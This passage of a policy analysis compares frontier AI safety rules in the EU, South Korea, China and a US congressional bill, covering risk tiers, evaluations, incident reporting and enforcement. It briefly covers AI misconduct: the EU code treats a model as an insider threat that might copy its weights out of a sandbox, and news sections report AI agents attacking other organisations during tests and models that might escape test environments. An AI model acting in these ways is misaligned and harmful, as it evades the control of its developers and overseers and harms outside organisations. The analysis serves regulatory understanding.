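Suppose a company sets its upper biological tier at the point where a model can guide a person without laboratory training through the hardest steps of making a pathogen, and a new model falls just short of it in tests. If similar tests have underestimated earlier models, the safety margin should lead the company to treat the new model as having reached the tier and apply the safeguards its framework prescribes for that tier.

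A signatory may continue to develop, release or use a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If they are not, it must take measures such as delaying the release, restricting access or withdrawing the model. It must then add safeguards and repeat the assessment. Like the deployment protocol proposed in 2023, the code attaches a consequence to a test result, and it applies this rule to development and in-house use as well as release. The signatory must complete the full assessment before release, and repeat it later if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the risks. It must also run lighter tests throughout the model's life, at points it chooses in advance.

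Finally, the developer sends the AI Office a model report, which must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and state the conditions under which that justification would fail. The report also includes all the relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test, so that officials can interpret the scores themselves. For its most capable models, the developer must normally repeat the full assessment and update the report every six months.

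The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, but a company acting in good faith may send the full version up to 15 business days late if it supplies an interim report. Officials might therefore first read the evidence after the public has started using the model. The Commission does not license models or approve them before release.

The public will see less than the AI Office does, because signatories have to publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. California is stricter about publication and requires large developers to put their frameworks online without this condition.

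### Developers set their own limits

The most serious objection to this procedure is that the company decides what counts as acceptable. Two developers could test equally dangerous models and reach opposite decisions while both following their own frameworks. A company that wants to release a model also has a reason to set the next tier just above the level the model has reached. The requirement to have at least one tier that the model hasn't reached doesn't prevent this and might encourage it.

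The code gives the AI Office several grounds for challenging a lax framework. A company's tiers must be measurable and the company must justify them, so the vague language that Stelling and colleagues found in voluntary frameworks would not satisfy the code. The AI Office sees the reasoning without redactions and can compare it with other developers' submissions. It could conclude that a permissive criterion fails to meet Article 55, even if the company applied that criterion faithfully. An auditor in Illinois will probably have no such basis for criticising a lax framework.

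This reply depends on officials being willing to overrule a company's judgement with their own. The code sets no common limit on the probability of a catastrophe, so officials would have to argue that a company's own limit was inappropriate. A common limit would have been hard to set in 2025 because nobody could estimate these probabilities well. But until officials or a court reject a company's criteria, nobody outside the AI Office can know how much risk the code permits.

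### Outside evaluators and the two exemptions

Before release, signatories must test the model themselves and also have qualified outside evaluators test it. These evaluators must not depend on the developer for money, operations or management, and the developer must give them adequate access, information and time. After release, the developer must also give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The developer may not retaliate against them for publishing their findings, as long as they follow certain rules, and normally cannot delay publication for more than 30 business days. These requirements are much more specific than the Seoul commitments.

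A developer can skip the tests before release if it shows that the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model on the risk in question, or if it fails to find a qualified evaluator despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days.

To use the first exemption, the developer must foresee no materially different way for the harm to happen, find that the new model scores at most negligibly higher on relevant benchmarks, and know of no other difference that would materially raise the risk. The exemption makes sense for a cheaper version of a model that outsiders have already examined. It should rarely apply to a model that sets new records, because such a model will usually score higher on the relevant benchmarks.

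But the reference model need not have had an outside examination. Any model released before 10 July 2025 can be the reference, provided the developer knows enough about it and has no reason to think its risks unacceptable. The code also lets developers disregard minor gains in ability that do not materially increase the risk. A company might therefore compare each new model with the last, and the small gains could add up without any outside examination. The developer has to explain its use of the exemption in the model report, so the AI Office could notice the pattern.

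The second exemption addresses a shortage of people who have both the technical skill and the expertise in, for example, virology that the code demands. Without it, those few people could block any release by declining to do the testing. A developer that uses the exemption must treat the lack of outside testing as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. However, the developer runs the search and judges who is qualified, and 20 business days is a short time to recruit a team for a new and difficult task.

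The Commission seems to consider this a weak point. Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, told reporters that advanced models are becoming harder to assess and that good evaluation needs expertise and enough time. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that the Commission sent companies guidance on carrying out external evaluations along with its first questions.

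### The security goal

To meet the cybersecurity duty, a signatory defines a "security goal" that names the attackers it intends to keep out. The goal must cover insiders and outside groups that do not work for a state. Samwald and colleagues describe such a group as about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation, and who have major hacking infrastructure but no existing access to the company. The signatory must add any other attackers it expects, given how capable its models are. The code does not expressly require every signatory to withstand a foreign intelligence service.

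The code's detailed measures include a register of every device that stores the weights, strong encryption, limits on who can access the weights, background checks on staff and regular security testing through attempted break-ins. A developer may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. The code also treats the model itself as a possible insider threat, so developers must isolate models in sandboxes (closed computing environments) to reduce the risk that a model copies its weights to the outside.

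These duties end when the developer publishes the weights, because theft is then no longer a risk. They also do not apply to a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download.

### Deadlines for reporting incidents

The code replaces the Act's "without undue delay" with deadlines that vary by type of harm and start when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved.

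| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights or a model copying itself out | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of duties protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

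The model's involvement can be indirect, and the developer must report even without proof if it thinks its model was reasonably likely to have been a cause. The first report covers what happened, who was harmed and how the developer has responded. Until the incident is resolved, the developer must send an update at least every four weeks. It must submit a final report, including a root cause analysis, within 60 days of the resolution.

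The list is broader than California's and includes the theft of model weights, even if no one has been hurt yet. The deadline for cybersecurity incidents is shorter than the deadline for deaths, perhaps because an intruder may still be active and other companies may be exposed.

### Who signed and who refused

In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies as signatories to the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Several of the others are small European firms to which the safety chapter may not apply. xAI signed only the safety chapter. When it announced this in July 2025, it supported the code's safety provisions but said that other parts were harmful to innovation and that the copyright rules were an overreach.

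Meta is the most prominent American developer to refuse to sign the Code of Practice. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, announced the decision on LinkedIn in July 2025, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond what the Act required. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list of signatories either.

A developer that does not sign the code must show the Commission that it complies with Article 55 by "alternative adequate means". For instance, it could submit its own safety framework with evidence that its tests and safeguards meet the law's requirements. Meta might be able to base such a case on its existing framework. The Future of Life Institute (2025) has compared that framework, and those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, with the code's measures.

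The code also affects companies that refuse to sign it. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers before the AI Office, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office expects developers to have signed the code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. If he is right, officials will hold non-signatories to much the same standard, and those companies will also have to explain why their methods are equivalent. Signatories have another small advantage, because the Commission must take their commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

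### The burden on firms

Kaplan's complaint that the code goes beyond the Act has some basis, since Article 55 mentions neither measurable risk tiers nor free access for outside researchers. But a developer cannot "assess and mitigate" a risk without some idea of how much risk is too much. Much of the code can therefore be read as an explanation of the Act.

How much extra work the code creates is less clear. Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, compared the third draft with the public documents of more than a dozen companies and found relevant passages from at least five companies for most of the safety measures. But CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the final chapter went far beyond what the industry was doing. These findings can both be right, because each measure may have a precedent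 somewhere while no single company carries out all of them, and writing a sentence in a policy document takes less work than running a test that meets the code's standard of rigour.

The code lets smaller companies write shorter reports and ask the AI Office for help. Any developer can reuse the parts of an assessment that remain valid and cover several closely related models in one report. These concessions are of little use to Meta, which can easily afford the work and objects to the obligations themselves.

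### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models they released before the duties began into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

The Commission can now demand information, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and require corrective measures, including a recall. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Article 101* lists the grounds, which include breaking the Act's rules, giving misleading answers and refusing access to a model. The Commission can impose a fine only if the developer acted intentionally or negligently, and must let the developer respond before it decides. The EU's Court of Justice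 can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The percentage exceeds the fixed sum when turnover is above €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million, which, unlike California's $1 million maximum, could influence a decision about a release.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August, on 24 August according to Mätzler or 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set covered safety, security, external evaluation and monitoring after release, and the other covered copyright and training data. Virkkunen said the safety questions went to about ten companies with the most advanced models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese firms, and the copyright questions to about 20. Mondaq reports that more than 30 companies received the copyright questions.

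By the time Virkkunen named OpenAI and Anthropic in October, both had admitted that their AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, had attacked other organisations during tests. The Commission's requests to the companies are a preliminary step that may lead to an investigation, though some news reports already called them one. On 6 November the Commission sent the two companies a second round of questions, asking how many such incidents there had been, which models were responsible and which incidents took place in Europe. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Virkkunen described the requests to journalists in Lisbon. As of December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have opened a formal investigation or fined any developer under these rules.

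She also said that the companies had filed incident reports, but that these did not give the Commission an overall picture, and that it had learned of some cases from the press. The developers themselves, she added, sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. A reporting deadline that starts when a company becomes aware of an incident gives little protection if the company fails to notice it.

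### Does the Act reach a model in testing?

The incidents exposed a dispute about the Act's scope. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, argue that current rules therefore do not cover the testing phase and leave Europeans unprotected. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers also disagree about the Act's scope.

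The Commission disagrees. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier says it can act against any developer from the testing phase onwards if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, a report from the news agency AFP. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports a narrower position from another official, who told journalists that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they will apply if a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market.

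The wording of the definition favours the sceptics when a developer has never released the model in any form. The Commission has a better argument when the escaped model is a version of one already on sale, since the code treats different versions as the same model. It can also cite Article 55, which expressly covers risks from a model's development, but only if the model meets the definition. Signatories have promised to manage risks throughout development, but a court would still have to decide whether the Act lets the Commission fine them for failing to do so before release. The duties may also not cover a model that a laboratory uses only for its own research, because the Commission's guidelines extend them only to some internal processes, such as those essential to a service the company sells.

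Even where the law clearly applies, the AI Office needs people who can challenge a developer's technical case. It has about 125 staff, which Benifei considers far too few for the risks involved. It has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing and opened a channel for whistleblowers. Its access to American models is also uncertain. After the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos, the EU waited months to test it, and an EU official told AFP that this could happen again.

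## The rules of South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act sets safety duties for very large models, but the government said when the Act took effect that no existing model met the conditions. China requires companies to pass a security assessment and file with the authorities before they offer a generative AI service to the public. The laws of California, New York and Illinois do not require this, though some US bills propose testing before release. But the Chinese assessment mostly concerns forbidden content, and China's published work on catastrophic risk is only advisory.

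### South Korea's three conditions

South Korea's AI Basic Act became law on 21 January 2025 and took effect on 22 January 2026. Most of it promotes the AI industry. The Ministry of Science and ICT, which enforces the act, says it kept duties and penalties to the necessary minimum, according to *22일 세계 첫 ‘AI 기본법’ 전면 시행…‘미완의 출발’* in the Seoul newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun. The rules for companies fall into three groups: labels on AI-generated content, duties for "high-impact" systems used in fields such as hiring and medicine, and safety duties for the largest models.

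Article 32 contains the safety duties. They apply to an AI only if it meets three conditions:

1. its training took at least 10^26 FLOP in total;
2. it uses the most advanced AI technology;
3. it risks a widespread and significant impact on human life, physical safety and fundamental rights.

South Korea's compute threshold is the same as the American one and ten times the EU's. In the United States, a general-purpose model above the threshold automatically counts as a frontier model, but in South Korea someone must also judge how advanced and how risky it is. South Korea's threshold is in a decree, so the government can change it without going back to the National Assembly. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes two layers beneath the decree: ministerial notices, which specify how to comply, and non-binding guidelines.

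A covered developer must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the AI's life cycle. It must also set up a risk management system to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results of both to the minister. A life cycle includes development, so the duties should start before release. The Act does not set an acceptable level of risk, require an outside evaluator or bar the developer from releasing a model that fails a test.

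A foreign developer above a certain size must appoint a representative in South Korea, who submits its safety results. Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), a law firm's briefing, lists three size thresholds, any one of which is enough: 1 trillion won in annual revenue, 10 billion won in revenue from AI services, or a daily average of more than 1 million Korean users.

### No model covered at the start

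Two days before the Act took effect, Kim Kyung-man, the ministry's head of AI policy, told reporters that no AI in South Korea or abroad met the criteria. ZDNet Korea's *정부 "AI기본법, 위험 대비 제도일 뿐…과도 규제 아냐"* (2026) quotes him calling the duty a precaution against more powerful future systems. Kyunghyang Shinmun instead reports the government as saying that no model anywhere had reached the compute threshold.

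That second version is hard to believe, because by 2025 independent estimates put xAI's Grok 3 well above 10^26 FLOP, and several American developers have released much stronger models since. Kim also said that the ministry would weigh compute together with the level of technology and other factors, so his statement is easier to defend if the other two conditions excluded those models. But a condition that excluded every leading model in January 2026 must be very demanding, and the ministry has not explained what the threshold is. As of December 2026, it does not appear to have announced that any model is covered.

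Korean companies have criticised the threshold on other grounds. On the day the Act took effect, they told ZDNet Korea that a model trained with more compute is not necessarily more dangerous, and that developers might lose the motivation to build large models if the government gave no clear test of risk. The ministry replied that compute was one means of judgement, not an absolute standard. It thereby conceded the companies' point about danger but left them less certain whether the law applies to them.

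### The draft rules of August 2026

In the summer of 2026 the ministry consulted on a draft notice on how to carry out Article 32. BSA (2026), a software trade association whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, described the draft's contents in its objections.

The draft counts all computation related to training, including data preparation and later fine-tuning, but lets a company exclude computation that did not contribute substantially to the AI's abilities. A company whose "substantial modification" makes someone else's model subject to the law takes on every duty. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and another company trains it further with 2 × 10^25. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the second company could become responsible for assessing risks from a training process it never saw, while the first would have no duties under Article 32.

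BSA wants the second company to be responsible only for the risks its own modification creates. This is partly reasonable, because a company that fine-tunes a model usually cannot inspect the original training data or test results. But nobody would then be responsible for the other risks of a model that had crossed the threshold. The ministry could instead require the second company to test the finished model for dangerous abilities, which it can do without knowing how the first company trained the original.

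The draft also adds deadlines for reporting incidents. A company would have to tell the ministry within 24 hours of becoming aware of an incident, then describe its initial response within 7 days of that first report. The final report, due within 15 days, would have to give the cause, the scale of the harm, the steps taken to remove any remaining risk and a plan to prevent a recurrence.

BSA objects to both the speed and the scope of the reporting duty. An incident would include any case in which a malfunction or similar cause turns a risk to life, body or fundamental rights into actual harm, and the Korean constitution's fundamental rights include privacy, property and freedom of occupation. A company could therefore end up reporting small errors. It might also list fewer risks in its assessments so that fewer events would count as incidents. The deadline for the final report is tight compared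 with the EU's code, which allows 60 days after an incident is resolved. BSA wants the reporting duty to begin only when the company has confirmed that a reportable incident occurred, but this would reward a slow investigation. New York avoids this problem by counting the time from when the company reasonably believes an incident occurred.

The association asked the ministry to postpone the notice altogether, because a working group of academics, companies and civil society organisations has been reviewing the Act since March 2026. The group is expected to consider whether compute is still the right criterion, whether the duties should attach to models or to the products built on them, and who should bear those duties. *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (김, 2026) reports that Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at Bae, Kim & Lee, criticised the Act at an event in Seoul in November for leaving it unclear who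 owes which duties, and for lacking procedures to assign blame and compensate victims when an AI causes an accident by acting on its own.

### Small fines and a grace period

The minister can investigate a suspected breach of Article 32 and order the company to stop or correct it. A company that ignores the order faces a fine of up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000). California's maximum fine is about 50 times higher. Korea's fine is so small that it could hardly influence a decision about a frontier model, so the Act depends on companies wanting to stay on good terms with the government.

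Even these sanctions are mostly on hold. The ministry promised a grace period of at least a year, so it will last until at least 22 January 2027. Until then, the ministry will investigate or fine companies only in exceptional cases, such as those involving deaths or serious violations of human rights. The duties still apply. Yoo (2025) reported in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* that the ministry rejected calls to suspend them.

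Some legislators want the state to have a more direct role. On 3 August 2026 Kim Sung-won of the People Power Party and other members introduced a bill to let the government designate and manage models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety. The state could then name a dangerous model instead of waiting for it to meet three uncertain conditions. The bill was one of nine to amend the Act in about six weeks, according to *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026). Another of the nine, from Kim Hyun of the Democratic Party, would make companies set limits in advance on what their AI agents may do.

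### China's check before release

China's main control on generative AI is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued these binding rules with six other government bodies in July 2023, and they took effect on 15 August. Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing from any provider whose public service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities". Officials read this phrase broadly enough to include ordinary chatbots.

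The company first assesses its own service or hires someone to do so. It then sends the assessment report to the provincial office of the CAC, along with documents that include its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. Provincial officials review the material and can test the service themselves before passing the case to the national office. Services that pass receive a filing number, and 302 had one by the end of 2024. Chinese law calls this a filing, but for a company that must complete it before opening to the public, it is much like applying for a licence.

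No compute threshold applies, so a small company's chatbot can need the same assessment as a frontier model. A company that builds its service on a model already on file can usually complete a simpler registration with the local office instead. The measures do not apply to organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so a laboratory could train a dangerous model and use it internally for months without an assessment under these rules.

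### What the assessment tests

The details come from TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, which published a technical document, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, in February 2024. A national standard on the same subject, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. "GB/T" means the standard is recommended rather than compulsory, but a company that departs from it has to persuade officials in some other way that its service is safe.

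The 2024 document lists 31 risks in five groups:

| Group | Number of risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of "core socialist values" | 8 | Inciting subversion of state power, promoting terrorism, obscenity |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, sex or age |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, revealing trade secrets |
| Violations of individuals' rights | 7 | Harming someone's health, reputation or privacy |
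| Unreliable answers in specialised services | 2 | Inaccurate medical information |

The company must have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks. It draws at least 1,000 of them at random, and at least 90 percent of the service's answers must be acceptable. A second bank contains questions the service should refuse, and the service must refuse at least 95 percent of a sample. A third contains questions it should answer, including some on Chinese politics and history, and it may refuse no more than 5 percent. This test stops a company from passing by blocking every sensitive topic. The document also requires checks on samples of the training data.

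The 31 risks do not include loss of control or help with cyberattacks or biological or chemical weapons, although the entries on terrorism and harm to health could cover some dangerous answers. The 2024 document advises providers to watch for models that might deceive people or replicate themselves, and for the use of AI to make malware and biological or chemical weapons, but it attaches no test or pass mark to this advice.

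The method would also need to change to measure catastrophic risk. A pass mark of 90 percent makes sense for offensive remarks, where each failure does limited harm, but a model that gave usable instructions for making a pathogen in one answer out of 100 would pass easily. The questions show little about how far a model could help a determined user over many exchanges, which is what testers of biological and cyber risks usually want to know.

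Still, the Chinese system shows that a government can examine hundreds of services before release without stopping the industry. Officials might not be able to do the same for catastrophic risks, since testing for them requires rarer skills and takes longer.

### Chinese work on frontier risks

Chinese institutions have written about catastrophic risks at length, but mostly in documents that bind nobody.

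| Document | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| *Interim Measures* on generative AI | In force since August 2023 | Binding |
| GB/T 45654-2025 | In force since November 2025 | Recommended standard, used in the binding assessment |
| *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* | September 2025 | Advice |
| *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* | July 2025 | Advice |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law | In force since January 2026 | Binding, but its AI article gives developers no specific safety duties |

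China's national computer emergency response centre and other institutions wrote the *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* under the CAC's guidance. The framework separates risks in the technology from risks in its use and from wider effects on society. The risks it names include the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and people losing control of advanced AI. It also proposes grading risks by how capable a system is, where people use it and how widely. Because the CAC oversees the filing system, the framework is some evidence of what future Chinese standards may cover.

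The *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* is closer to what Western developers publish. It was written by Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. It proposes two kinds of threshold for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. A "red line" marks an intolerable outcome, and a "yellow line" is an early warning that a model may be approaching one. A model below the yellow line can proceed under routine monitoring. If a model crosses the yellow line, the developer should add safeguards and restrict deployment. If it crosses a red line, the developer should suspend deployment or development.

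In July 2025 the laboratory published tests of recent models against these thresholds and found that none crossed a red line. Most crossed the yellow line for persuasion, and the researchers could not rule out that most had also crossed it for biological and chemical risks. The framework is voluntary, so Chinese companies can currently ignore it, but a mandatory version would resemble the EU's code of practice. The three Chinese companies that missed their Seoul commitment could have used the framework as a template.

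China's amended Cybersecurity Law moved AI safety into a national statute on 1 January 2026. Its new article commits the state to supporting AI research, improving ethical rules and strengthening risk monitoring and assessment. The article gives regulators a firmer basis for later rules but does not require developers to run any particular test.

### Who decides in each country

In South Korea, the ministry writes the procedures, and the developer largely decides which risks are acceptable. The developer also does the checking and submits the results to officials, who can investigate, but no independent auditor has to confirm them. 정 (2026), in *[AI 세이프가드] ③ AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다……한국의 'AI 안전 시험장' 가보니*, reports that the government's AI Safety Institute is building a national system for safety evaluation. That system could in time give the ministry its own test results. The minister can order a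 company to end a breach of the law, but the Act gives the minister no clear power to block a model for still being too dangerous once its developer has assessed it, taken some measures and submitted the results.

In China, state bodies write the standard and the CAC reviews the company's assessment. The CAC can keep a service from the public by withholding the filing, and can order a provider to suspend a service that breaks the rules. No authority has as much power over release under the EU's Act or the three US state laws, which let developers launch without approval. The CAC applies this power mainly to content. For biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, Chinese developers still choose their own tests and decide for themselves whether to stop.

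## The FRONTIER Act in the US Congress

The FRONTIER Act is a bill in the US House of Representatives that would set a national standard for frontier developers. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9925. Its transparency duties resemble California's, and its compliance audit resembles Illinois's. It adds two controls that none of the three state laws has. A licensed outsider would judge whether the largest developers' safeguards are good enough, and a cabinet secretary could suspend a model. The bill would also stop states from imposing most frontier safety duties of their own. It has not become law, and in November 2026 Trahan was rewriting it.

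### Three tiers of developer

The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into tiers by computing power, revenue and spending on AI. The revenue and spending figures cover the previous 36 months and include a developer's affiliates. Developers in each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Duties that begin here |
|---|---|---|
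| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 FLOP | Transparency reports and incident reports |
| Large | Also has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | A published safety framework, a yearly compliance audit, registration, and a summary every three months of the risks from internal use |
| Very large | Also has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside body |

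California's upper tier starts at $500 million in annual revenue. The FRONTIER Act's large tier requires much less revenue, so it would include many young laboratories funded mainly by investors. But a developer has to meet both the spending and revenue thresholds, so a laboratory that had spent $5 billion in three years and earned $40 million would stay in the lowest tier.

A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise these thresholds by regulation but could not lower them. This restriction is strange because only Congress could then extend the law to smaller models as they became more dangerous.

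A developer in the lowest tier must include in its transparency report any assessments of catastrophic risk that it made under its safety framework, but it does not need a framework, so it may have nothing to include. The duty to report incidents is more demanding for such a developer. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it has happened, and must tell the police within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Reportable incidents include any unauthorised access to a model's weights and any loss of control of a model, whereas California and New York count these only if someone has been hurt.

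The maximum fine for breaking these rules would be $1 million per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation, so a large developer that went 60 days without a required audit could owe $60 million. The US attorney general could also ask a court to order compliance. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports and bring cases themselves, although a federal lawsuit over the same violation would pause theirs. Lori Trahan's office (2026) said of the same arrangement in an earlier draft that having several enforcers would keep the federal government from being "a single point of failure".

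### Minimum requirements for safety frameworks

Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer's safety framework would have to cover nine topics, nearly all of which also appear in California's law. California lets the company decide what its framework says about them, while the Act would have the Under Secretary set minimum requirements by regulation within 180 days of enactment and review them every year.

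Those regulations must address each of the nine matters, but the bill gives no indication of how strict they should be. One Under Secretary might require every developer to test for biological misuse with the model's safeguards removed and to state in advance which result would stop a release, while another might only repeat the headings in the statute. Since the Secretary of Commerce appoints the Under Secretary, the strictness of the rules would depend heavily on who was president.

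The bill also has a drafting gap. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Lori Trahan's office says that a framework must conform to the minimum requirements. But section 4 of the bill, which creates the duty to have a framework and the fines for breaching it, only requires the framework to cover the nine matters. A developer could argue that it had complied with section 4 even if its framework did not meet the regulations.

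### The yearly compliance audit

Within a year of enactment, each large developer would have to hire an independent auditor to check whether it was following its own framework. The auditor would need experience working with experts in frontier model safety, but not a government licence. Neither side could have a financial interest in the other, and the developer could not make the fee depend on the audit's result.

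The auditor is entitled to see unredacted documents and to examine staff and systems. The developer can require this to happen on its premises and can restrict note-taking. The auditor then writes a report on whether the developer has "substantially complied", listing any material departures from the framework and the developer's reasons for them. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the staff responsible for the framework have enough power to carry it out. Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

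As in Illinois, the audit checks whether a company has kept its own promises, so its value would depend on how specific the Under Secretary's minimum requirements were.

### The assessment of very large developers

The largest companies would also need an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body that the government licenses to judge whether their safety measures are adequate. Trahan's office argued that private organizations can adapt faster than a federal regulator.

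An applicant for a licence submits a plan that describes its tests and methods, its staff's qualifications, and how it will keep up with new technology. The Under Secretary must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan is adequate. The Under Secretary must revoke the licence if the IVO loses its independence, departs from its plan in a way that materially impairs its work, or relies on obsolete methods. The IVO also loses its licence if models it has verified prove inadequately protected, unless it identified the problem and the developer failed to make the changes it recommended.

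The assessment would proceed as follows:

1. The developer hires an IVO and gives it access to unredacted records, staff and systems.
2. At least every six months, the IVO sends a report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. It identifies weaknesses in the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards, and recommends corrections.
3. The developer has 14 days to tell the IVO in writing what it has done or intends to do.
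4. The IVO has another 7 days to give a signed opinion on whether that is enough.
5. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the Under Secretary the IVO's opinion and a summary of the findings. It also publishes a redacted copy of the report.

When new evidence undermines an earlier finding, the IVO must send a supplementary report within seven days rather than wait six months. If it decides a model falls below the bill's safety benchmark in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment at any time, for instance after an incident.

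This is a much stronger check than the compliance audit, because the IVO can criticise the framework itself. However, it is unclear whether the developer must follow the IVO's recommendations. Suppose an IVO finds that a company's protections against biological misuse are too weak and advises it to verify customers' identities. The company replies that it will do so next year, and the IVO's opinion is that this is too late. The company has met its deadlines, and the bill sets no fine for continuing to sell the model in the meantime. The Under Secretary's rules must cover "circumstances mandating corrective action", but that phrase appears among the rules for licensing IVOs and may not bind developers. The published report would still embarrass the company and might help victims in a later lawsuit.

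The assessments might also start late. Existing very large developers have a year to hire an IVO after the Under Secretary licenses the first one with room for a client, and the bill sets no deadline for that licence. If the licensing rules take the full 180 days, no company would have to hire an IVO until about 18 months after enactment.

IVOs will find it hard to stay independent in such a small market. Few companies meet the very large threshold, so an IVO might earn most of its income from one of them. The ban on fees that depend on the result applies to compliance auditors, but the bill leaves the terms for IVOs to the regulations. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on how independent the IVOs were.

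The bill also protects IVOs from lawsuits if a model they assessed causes a catastrophe. Victims could sue only over death or serious injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, few organisations would take the work, since a single disaster could bankrupt them. But an IVO that was merely careless would pay nothing to the victims, so its main reason to be careful would be the threat of losing its licence.

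### When benefits outweigh risk

IVOs would judge whether developers achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of each.

In the simplest version of this calculation, a model passes if its expected benefits exceed the probability of a catastrophe multiplied by the loss it would cause. Suppose a new model will bring $40 billion in benefits, and the worst realistic outcome is an engineered pandemic that would cost $10 trillion. The model passes if the chance of that pandemic is below 0.4 percent.

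| Estimated chance of the pandemic | Expected loss | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | $10 billion | Pass |
| 0.4 percent | $40 billion | Break even |
| 1 percent | $100 billion | Fail |

One competent IVO might estimate a model's chance of causing a catastrophe at 0.1 percent and another at 1 percent, and nobody could show which was right. It would take a long time to learn from experience, because even if each model had a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, there would be about a 37 percent chance that 100 such models caused none. Companies choose their own IVOs, so they would have a reason to prefer one whose methods tended to produce low estimates.

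The benefits are uncertain too. If the company persuaded its IVO that the model was worth $120 billion, the model would pass even with a 1 percent chance of a pandemic. The bill does not specify whether to count the company's profits, how many years of benefits to include, or whether to subtract what people could already do with an existing model. That last choice could decide the result, because a model slightly better than its competitors may be very useful in total but add little to what people can already do.

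Taken literally, the benchmark would also allow some models that were certain to cause a catastrophe. For example, a model that would cause $2 billion in damage, twice the bill's threshold, would pass if it brought $40 billion in benefits.

A cost-benefit test is still a reasonable place to start. Regulators approve medicines with dangerous side effects when the benefits are large enough, and a rule that allowed no risk would prohibit every frontier model. But drug companies can measure benefits and harms in trials, and the patients who hope to be cured are the ones who face the side effects. Much of the benefit of a frontier model goes to its customers and shareholders, while a pandemic caused with its help would also kill people who never used it.

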